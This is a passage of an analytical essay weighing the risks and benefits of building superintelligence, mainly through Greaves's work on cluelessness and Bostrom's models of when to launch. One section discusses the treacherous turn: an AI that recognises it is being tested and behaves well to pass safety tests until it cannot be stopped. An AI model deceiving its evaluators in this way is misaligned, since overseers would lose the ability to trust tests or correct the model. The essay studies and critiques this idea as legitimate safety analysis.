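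The same thing happens with superintelligence. If we treat "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" as equally probable, each gets a half. If we split the second possibility into "ageing continues" and "ageing ends" and treat all three as equally probable, the probability that everyone dies falls to a third. Splitting the second possibility further can make that probability as small as we like.

A similar problem arises with quantities. Suppose you know only that a 60-mile journey takes between one and three hours. Two hours is the midpoint, so the chance of arriving within two hours seems to be a half. But the average speed must then be between 20 and 60 miles an hour, and any speed above 30 gets you there within two hours. Those speeds make up three quarters of the range, so the chance now seems to be three quarters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014)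 mentions a real example from climate science, the time ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls. AI forecasters can likewise consider either the years until superintelligence or the speed of progress, and spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other.

Many philosophers have concluded we should give up the principle. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because statisticians who analyse medical trials often begin with a similar assumption, and most of us trust the results. She defends a restricted version for cases where the evidence really is symmetrical, although she admits nobody has worked out exactly what the restriction should be.

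### From "it's uncertain" to "it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term results of a radical new technology. He said that nobody knew what the printing press would change, but people were right to go ahead with it, as they were with fire. He called extinction through AI a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine, and recommended going ahead with AI too. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that Cowen had moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander calls this step the safe uncertainty fallacy and looks for an unstated premise that might justify it.

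Perhaps the premise is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should assume a low risk unless somebody gives us a strong reason not to. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long. We would have no record of earlier visits from which to work out a rate. For AI, people can choose a record that suits them. About a hundred major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species, such as *Homo erectus*, replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both comparisons are loose, since no earlier invention could outthink its inventors and no early human set out to design a successor.

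Judging the danger by counting possible futures repeats the mistake about the book covers. Extinction is only one possibility, and the aliens might instead want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. But if we think of a hundred such stories and only one ends in our deaths, it doesn't follow that the danger is 1%.

A third suggestion is to treat a risk as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when some doctors said there was no evidence it could spread between people, though nobody had yet done a study that could have found any.

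Cowen's case is better than this if we read it as an appeal to evidence, with fire and printing as part of a track record. He also warns that destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people tend to become gloomier the longer they argue about the future. Both points could justify a lower estimate of the risk, but they depend on knowing something about how technologies turn out and how people reason. If nobody could foresee anything, Cowen couldn't foresee that going ahead with AI would turn out well.

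For the same reason, "we will all die" doesn't follow from "it's uncertain". The starship's arrival wouldn't show that the aliens were hostile. Someone who answers every hopeful forecast about superintelligence with "you can't know that" and then predicts extinction has applied the doubt to only one side.

Alexander allows one case in which ignorance leads to 50%. If someone asks you whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he thinks you should say the chance is 50%, because you know nothing about either word. Anyone who understands the word "superintelligence" already knows more than that. A probability of 50% also couldn't be the default for every claim about superintelligence, because "everyone dies", "ageing continues" and "ageing ends" can't each be 50% likely.

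### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves analyses in detail the kind of situation faced by Hansson's woman, who might start a war by cancelling a dinner or by going to it. In Greaves's version, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. One of that child's descendants might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

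Each story of this kind has an equally plausible counterpart in which refusing to help leads to the dictator. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probabilities, so they add nothing to the expected value of either choice. She calls this simple cluelessness. The gods invented in replies to Pascal's wager also come in such pairs.

The actual effects probably won't cancel. Suppose each effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. Their total then behaves like the position of a person who tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. After 10,000 steps, the person will on average be about 80 steps from where they began, and this average distance grows with the number of steps. Helping the old lady may therefore make an enormous difference to history, but our reasons to expect a good difference and a bad one cancel out.

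Complex cluelessness, by contrast, occurs when we have some reasons to think that one option's less predictable effects will tend to be much better, other reasons to think the same about the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care might also make governments less inclined to provide it themselves. We can't turn the argument about overpopulation into the one about underpopulation by changing a word, as we can with the stories about the old lady. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident in a claim merely because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

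We can test which kind of cluelessness applies to superintelligence by swapping "build" and "don't build" in each story and checking whether it stays equally plausible. MIRI's story is that a superintelligence would seek resources and remove anyone able to interfere with it. The swapped story makes no sense, because if nobody builds a superintelligence, there is nothing to seek the resources. Bostrom's story is that people go on ageing because nobody has invented a cure. The swapped story, in which they go on ageing because somebody built a machine that could invent one, is much less plausible. The main arguments therefore fail the test for simple cluelessness. The distant effects of building superintelligence on who meets whom, and which children they have, may still pass it, and we can ignore those that do.

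*Why They Disagree* used several AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, compared 9,182 pairs of hopeful and gloomy ones, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, and expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and added that there is no second chance after extinction. Their arguments concern different mechanisms rather than mirroring each other, and somebody could accept some of each.

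The structure of their arguments differed too. LeCun had three separate arguments for his conclusion, so if one failed he would still have two, whereas Yampolskiy's premises formed a single chain. Cowen mocks such chains when he complains about nine-part arguments, and the arithmetic partly supports him. If nine necessary steps each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 39%. But a 39% risk of extinction would be terrifying, and the hope that superintelligence will end ageing also requires several steps. The podcast study is limited evidence, since its speakers are the guests of one programme and AI models did most of the sorting.

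*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. That would not help anyone who thinks the arguments about superintelligence cancel, because it would remove a reason to think that even the stories about the old lady cancel.

Complex arguments don't have to leave everyone feeling clueless, either. Someone who has examined MIRI's reasoning and found it much stronger or much weaker than Bostrom's can weigh the two, and so no longer meets Greaves's third condition. Greaves also points out that people face similarly conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most manage to decide.

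### Ranges of probability and the small-improvement test

If we have good but conflicting reasons, a single probability may be more precise than our knowledge justifies. The theory of imprecise probabilities instead represents a person's opinion by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. After seeing a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, every member puts the chance of heads at 50%. For a coin that might be biased in any way, the members' estimates range from 0% to 100%.

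A defender of precise probabilities would assign 50% to heads for both coins, but on very different evidence. Assigning 50% also differs from suspending judgement. Someone who assigns 50% should be happy to pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads, while someone who has suspended judgement might reasonably refuse to bet on either side.

People seem to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Imagine an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which makes sense if they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think blue is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. These people apparently prefer bets with known odds. We know the odds of dying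 from ageing much better than the odds of dying from superintelligence, so some of the opposition to superintelligence may come from the same preference. People disagree about whether that preference is rational.

Suppose a committee's estimates of the danger from superintelligence run from 1% to 90%, and its members disagree about whether building it would be better than not building it. Greaves considers three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an option unless every member prefers another, so people may build superintelligence or not. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no member prefers another, so it forbids both options, as the strong precautionary principle does. Under the third rule, there is no definite answer about which option is permissible, and Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. None of the rules treats the two options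 as exactly equal in value.

If two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one makes it better than the other. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But a slightly better legal career, say with a little more pay, doesn't seem better than the career in music either. So the original two careers weren't equal, even though neither was better.

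A real tie is different because a slight improvement to either option would break it. In the old story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. One extra handful on the left would give it a reason to choose that pile.

We can use a small added benefit to test the claim that the arguments about superintelligence cancel out. Suppose we discover that superintelligence, if it went well, would also cure the common cold. If the two sides were exactly balanced before, this should now decide the matter in favor of building it, despite the danger of extinction. If we discover instead that not building it would make electricity slightly cheaper, that should decide the matter against building it. Hardly anybody would change their mind for either reason, which shows that people who say the arguments cancel out mean they can't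 tell which side is stronger, not that the two sides are equal.

The committee example shows how this can happen. One member calculates that building superintelligence would lead to 500 million more deaths on average than not building it, and another calculates that it would lead to 300 million fewer. If we find a benefit that would save another thousand lives, the first member's figure changes to 499,999,000 more deaths and the second's to 300,001,000 fewer, so they still disagree about what to do.

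The test can show that a person's reasons don't tie, but not why, and philosophers dispute the explanation. There may be a correct comparison that the person doesn't know, or "better" may be too vague to give an answer. Ruth Chang thinks two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She gives the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom was more creative, though it would be odd to call them equally creative. With superintelligence, part of the difficulty is ignorance about probabilities, which research could reduce. Another part is how to compare the end of humanity with billions of separate deaths, which more forecasting won't answer.

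### Estimates of the danger with and without AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord made one of the few attempts to put AI and other dangers on a single scale. He estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years. The figures were his own judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

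| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI whose aims conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

In 2023, Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and cited a survey in which the median AI researcher said 5% to 10%. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran that survey in 2022 among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median answer was 5% when they asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 10% when they asked other respondents about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The second question describes a narrower event, which can't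 be more likely than the broader one, so these answers are rough impressions.

Individual estimates vary even more. According to *Wizards and prophets of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson implied a figure below 2%, and Cowen said that nobody can know. MIRI's figure is more than 90%. These estimates may also refer to different events over different periods. The figures from 2020 to 2023 are out of date, because the people who gave them hadn't seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

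Superintelligence might also remove some of the other dangers. Taking AI out of Ord's total leaves roughly 1 in 15, or about 7%. If *a* is the chance that superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe, *b* is the chance of one from other causes without it, and *r* is the share of those other dangers that it would remove, then the total risk with superintelligence is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) × *b*

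Without superintelligence, the total is *b*. If *b* is Ord's 7%, a superintelligence that removed every other danger would make humanity safer only if its own danger were below 7%. If it removed half of them, its own danger would have to be below about 3.6%. Ord's estimate for AI is above both thresholds, and it includes the possibility that nobody builds such a system this century, so his estimate assuming somebody does would be higher still. Someone who accepted Aaronson's figure could reach the opposite conclusion. This calculation covers only catastrophes for humanity as a whole and leaves out the benefit to individuals of living longer.

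The share that superintelligence would remove could also be small or even negative. Some of the 7% comes from disasters that would happen before anyone built it. Engineered pandemics make up almost half of the 7%, and Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence could make them more likely by giving many more people the skill to design a virus. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse and made enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people, but its attacks largely failed. A similar cult with a superintelligent adviser might succeed. Companies can train their systems to refuse to help, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to anyone trying to make a pandemic virus.

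Nielsen takes seriously the reply that superintelligence would also help defenders. Governments could control the machines that make DNA, screen orders for dangerous sequences, and use AI to look for new threats. But he sees no reason why defence should always be as easy as attack. Nuclear weapons are relatively simple, and protecting a city from them is extremely hard. The claim that superintelligence would reduce the baseline risk therefore needs evidence about particular weapons and defences.

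### Signs of safety that a dangerous AI could fake

Testing may not give better estimates. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a dangerous system might understand that it was being tested and behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he calls the treacherous turn. Developers could therefore keep such a system in a closed environment, give it many chances to do harm, and still release it because it behaved well.

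In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering, and that a deer burning to death unseen in a forest seems to suffer pointlessly. Sceptical theists reply that God may have a reason humans can't understand, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. In the same way, Bostrom denies that we can conclude an AI is safe just because it seems safe.

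Critics argue that the religious version takes scepticism too far. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If the suffering might serve some greater good that nobody can understand, the theist seems to have no confident reason to help.

Danaher finds two possible, opposing lessons for AI. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd as a general principle. A clever enough system could hide its abilities as well as its aims, so for all anyone knows, a self-driving car might already be a superintelligence hiding what it can do. It would be strange to let a bare possibility override everything engineers have learned from testing machines. The other lesson is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. If nobody can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these lessons,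 but asks what standard of possibility the debate should use.

Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system would always pass their test. If a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should lower their estimate to about 17%. If it would pass 80% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 44%, and if it would always pass, their estimate should stay at 50%. Bostrom's point is therefore a reason to give good behaviour less weight, and to give it no weight only if a dangerous system would fake it perfectly. Even then, a pass isn't evidence of danger, so opponents of superintelligence can't use it to support their case.

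If a system would fake good behaviour perfectly, opponents can't name any behaviour that would persuade them it was safe, so they have to base their prediction on other evidence, such as how training shapes a system's aims. Supporters lose the easiest way to show that people would survive superintelligence. They can't point to its benefits instead because, as Danaher notes, an AI that helps people for a few years could still be harmful in the long run. The evidence about ageing and engineered plagues is unaffected, since it doesn't come from testing AI systems.

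The damage to supporters seems greater, because their case needs some assurance that a particular system is safe, whereas opponents can argue from the lack of it. But the opponents' advantage depends on how well a dangerous system could deceive its testers, and researchers can study that. Bostrom allows that there may be a short period when a system has begun to think of deceiving people but hasn't yet learned to hide the thought. Tests on systems at or below that level could still be informative.

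## Comparing the risk of death with and without superintelligence

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery raises questions that a comparison to Russian roulette doesn't. The patient needs to know how dangerous the operation is, how long they might live with and without it, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. In his working paper, Bostrom tries to answer the same questions about superintelligence with numbers. The paper is the fullest attempt so far to quantify the reversed argument.

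Bostrom counts only people who already exist and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. When readers on LessWrong objected that he had left out future people, he answered that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

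### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that without it, the average person alive today would live another 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If that risk stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

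If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if *x* is below about 97%. At 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the 40 years that people would have without it, perhaps because it fails to cure ageing. Then (1 − *x*) × 60 has to be greater than 40, so *x* has to be below 33%. The limit rises if life also gets better. If each of those 60 years is worth two years of life as it is now, the limit is 67%, and if each is worth ten, it is 93%.

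The average of 42 years in this example combines a 97% chance that everyone would die on the day of the launch with a 3% chance that everyone would live for centuries. A person could reasonably refuse that gamble even though it offers two more years of life on average, and Bostrom's later models partly account for this.

In the version on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if people develop superintelligence reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version, he uses "plausible" instead. The weaker word is more accurate, because the result depends on how much longer people would live if the launch went well, and nobody has observed that.

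### How long to wait for a safer launch

The next model adds the possibility of a better surgeon. Safety research may make superintelligence less dangerous every year, but people go on dying while they wait for it. Bostrom uses four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | The chance that a launch today would kill everyone | 20% or 50% |
| *r* | The yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance | 0.105 |
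| *m*₀ | The yearly death rate before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| *m*₁ | The yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% |

In the example, the risk falls each year by 10% of its current value, from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%. The formula treats this fall as continuous, so *r* is 0.105 instead of 0.1.

Suppose the risk is now 50%. Waiting a year reduces it by five percentage points, and an extra 5% chance of 1,400 years adds 70 years to life expectancy. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which would have given them a 50% chance of 1,400 years. This lowers life expectancy by 17.5 years, so it is better to wait. If the risk is only 10%, another year of waiting reduces it by one percentage point. That adds 14 years, but the chance of dying before the launch subtracts 31.5, so it is better to launch.

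Somewhere between these two risks, the gain from waiting slightly longer equals the loss. If the risk at that moment is *p*, each further year of waiting gains *r* × *p* × 1,400 years, plus the year itself, and loses *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. The two are equal when:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With the values in the table, *p* is 0.0243 divided by 0.1304, or about 19%. People should wait until safety work has reduced the risk to this level, and then launch. The best delay is therefore:

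*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The formula uses the natural logarithm (ln) because the risk falls by the same proportion each year. If the result is zero or less, people should launch at once.

For an initial risk of 20%, the number in the square brackets is 1.074, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. For an initial risk of 50%, the same steps give 9.4 years. In both cases, the launch takes place when the risk is about 19%, because the initial risk affects how long people should wait but not the level of risk at which they should launch.

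The next table gives the best delay for several initial risks and rates of safety progress. The second column gives the risk below which people should launch immediately.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once below | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
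| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The delays come from Bostrom's table, except the one for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. He printed 14.3 years for it, but a LessWrong commenter who recalculated the table noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

Surprisingly, the table shows that very slow safety progress can favour launching at once. If surgeons are hardly improving, a patient who puts off an operation gets sicker and gains almost nothing. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, waiting a year gains about seven years of life expectancy but loses 17.5. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because the risk soon reaches an acceptable level. Waits are longest when the risk is very high and falls slowly but steadily.

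Recalculating the best delay each year gives the same launch date, so people who followed the formula would not keep postponing the launch. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 45% after a year of waiting, and the best delay from then on is 8.4 years, one year less than before.

People who accept all of Bostrom's death rates can still disagree by many years about when to launch. Someone who starts from a 95% chance of extinction, which is close to MIRI's figure, should wait more than 15 years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. Someone who starts from 5%, the lower of the two median answers in Grace's survey of AI researchers, should launch as soon as possible. Both also need a value for *r*, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured it.

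The length of the delay sometimes matters little. If the initial risk is 20%, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and the best delay, eight months, gives just under 1,121. Waiting five years would reduce the risk to 12% and still give about 1,094 years, only 2% below the maximum. Someone with any additional reason to avoid extinction could therefore wait five years and lose little life expectancy. If the initial risk is 50%, the delay matters much more, because launching at once gives 700 years and the best delay gives about 910.

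### Distant years, better years and dislike of risk

Many people care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, a year of life ten years from now counts for about three quarters of a year today, and one 100 years from now counts for about a twentieth.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44% if people can choose only between launching now and never launching. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years if it is 50%.

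Bostrom examines what follows if people discount their own future, but he doesn't claim that they should. Someone might object that they shouldn't discount it at all, since a toothache next year will hurt as much as one today. He separately counts the chance of dying before a benefit arrives.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each year is twice as good as a year now and the discount rate is still 3%, people facing a 20% risk should launch at once, and those facing 50% should wait 6.7 years. Making life a thousand times better would change these answers little. With safety improving by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 34%. People who wait can still hope for the same life, so the better it is, the more it also matters to reach it safely. The Pascal-style arguments discussed earlier leave out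 the option of launching later with better odds.

Bostrom also accounts for people's dislike of risk. Few people would toss a coin if heads doubled their remaining life and tails killed them, even though the average outcome is the same as not tossing it. He therefore assumes that each additional year is worth a little less than the one before, and takes the size of the effect from studies in health economics. A person with these preferences would toss the coin only if heads made their remaining life at least two and a half times as long. In the last example, this lengthens the best delay from zero to 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%. The risk at launch would then be about 18% and 21%, respectively.

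This amount of caution is fairly mild. Some people would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death no matter how many extra years they could gain. Without discounting, Bostrom's main formula can't describe such people, because in it a long enough life outweighs any risk short of certain death. He gets similar delays from a formula that caps the value of a life, but he adjusts that formula to match the same mild caution, so this result doesn't show what a much more cautious person should do.

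### Pausing when the system exists

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today. But developers would first have to build a system capable of superintelligence, and could then pause before deploying it widely. Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after they had built it, because researchers could examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work.

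In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and by 25% over the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. Over the first 1.3 years, the risk falls by almost half.

If the system already exists and the slower of the two middle rates applies, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Pausing for 1.3 years would lower a 50% risk to about 26% at launch. These pauses end exactly when safety progress slows down in Bostrom's assumed schedule. His reasons for expecting early progress are sensible, but he has no measurements to support the particular rates, so we shouldn't treat 1.3 years as a finding about how long a pause should be.

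If people can also control how soon the system exists, hurrying is often best in the same model. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk would fall by 5% a year in the meantime. For an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan would be to skip those ten years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Even at 80%, the best launch date would be almost three years earlier than with no hurrying or pausing.

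This result assumes that the only harm from hurrying is the loss of the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. An opponent could reply that a rush also makes developers careless, or leaves rivals so close behind them that stopping would be too risky. If so, they might lose the pause that was supposed to make the rush worthwhile.

The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate during it. In the same scenario, if death rates doubled once the system existed, for example because weaker AI had spread the skill to make biological weapons, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months. If ordinary medicine had already reduced death rates to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

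Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because pauses can go wrong.

### What safety tests add

The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what developers learn during it. In another model, Bostrom supposes that developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They think its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They test it each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

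The average of the seven risks starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. The developers should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. They can launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

With the slower middle rate, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With a middle rate of 10% a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Developers are better off in both cases, because testing lets them launch systems sooner if they seem safe and later if they seem dangerous.

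The benefit is small, at most about 4% in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios, partly because the imagined tests are infrequent and crude. They can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also depend on dangerous systems usually failing them, which a system capable of a treacherous turn wouldn't do. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must be willing to act on a bad result.

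### Whose life expectancy

The figure of 40 years is an average, and people have very different amounts of life left. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the timing formula, someone old or ill with nine years left should want to launch at once. A child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk had fallen to 11%.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. He thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. He argues that moral views that give extra weight to benefits for the worst off would favour launching sooner than the averages suggest, because many of the worst off would benefit from an earlier launch.

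One view of a good life, however, favors waiting considerably longer before launching superintelligence. Someone might think that dying at 30 is a great misfortune but that life after about 70 adds little. The old would then gain little from a launch, while the young could lose the ordinary lifespan they were counting on.

Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth having because it now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many people still value their lives at 80, but weaker evidence about how much people would risk today for the chance to be alive at 800.

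Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on LessWrong that the calculation omits ordinary wishes, such as wanting one's children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones had already compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction each year.

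The danger therefore builds up differently in the two models. Bostrom's patient has one operation, and waiting makes it safer. Jones's planner is more like someone who takes a well-paid but dangerous job and has to decide when to retire. If the yearly risk were 1%, the total risk would be about 10% after ten years and 33% after forty.

Jones found that the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly additional wealth loses its value, as a tenth winter coat helps someone far less than the first, which can keep them alive. If more income would add little to people's already comfortable lives, they have little reason to risk dying for faster growth.

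If the AI also reduces death rates, the planner can accept a much greater total risk. Earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall helps explain why. As societies get richer, they gain less from buying more things, but an additional year of life remains valuable.

The reversed argument therefore depends far more on the promise of longer life than on the promise of wealth. A supporter who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich but leave ageing unchanged can't use Bostrom's calculation to justify accepting a high risk.

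### Disputes over the inputs

One LessWrong commenter called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million or a billion years would have made launching immediately the best choice in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He had wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because he had seen critics of AI claim the opposite. But he denied that a billion years would favor launching immediately so widely in his fuller models.

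He is right, and a much longer life wouldn't have that effect in his simple timing model either. When the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it reaches 19.2% if success gives them a billion years of life, compared with 18.6% if it gives them 1,400 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the prospect of a billion years shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 9.1.

Lowering the number of years people would live after the launch changes the result much more than raising it. If they would live only 60 more years, they should wait until the risk had fallen to 6.4%, which would take almost 11 years from an initial risk of 20%. The result therefore depends much more on whether superintelligence would largely cure ageing than on whether people would then live for 1,400 years or far longer.

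Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, objected that the conclusion follows trivially from the assumptions. If only AI can make people immortal, and people should risk almost anything to make the present generation immortal, then they should take the risk of building AI. This objection is fair when the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, but less fair to the timing model, in which the same assumptions can favor waiting 15 years or more.

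Doubts about the cure have little effect on how much risk is acceptable unless we also discount future years. If survivors of the launch have only a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, and otherwise live the 40 they would have had anyway, they live 176 years on average. Launching at once is then still better than never launching if the risk is below 77%. With a discount rate of 3%, that limit falls to about 7%, which is lower than many estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks a cure is unlikely and also cares less about the distant future can therefore reject a launch they would accept if only one of these were true.

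Biotechnology might also greatly extend life without superintelligence. One commenter complained that Bostrom modelled safety progress in great detail but gave no probability of this happening within the next few decades. If there were a 50% chance that biotechnology would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 49%.

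Bostrom considers better medicine as a variation on the main model. In one example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will soon drop by 90%. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them could expect to still be alive then. In the comments, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He noted that this progress has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

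Other readers asked why Bostrom had ignored cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, some people who die during a delay could still be revived. If a successful superintelligence could revive half of those who die during a delay, and the initial risk was 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay would rise from eight months to more than seven years. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades. But hardly anybody signs up, so at current rates cryonics would save very few of those who die during a delay.

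The calculation also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. Another commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify an immediate launch only if the risk of killing everyone were below about 1 in 78,000. This is an extreme case, and many expensive medicines have become cheap, but a supporter who relies on average life expectancy has to explain how the cure would reach ordinary people. Bostrom discusses how the timing affects different groups but sets aside most other questions about who would benefit.

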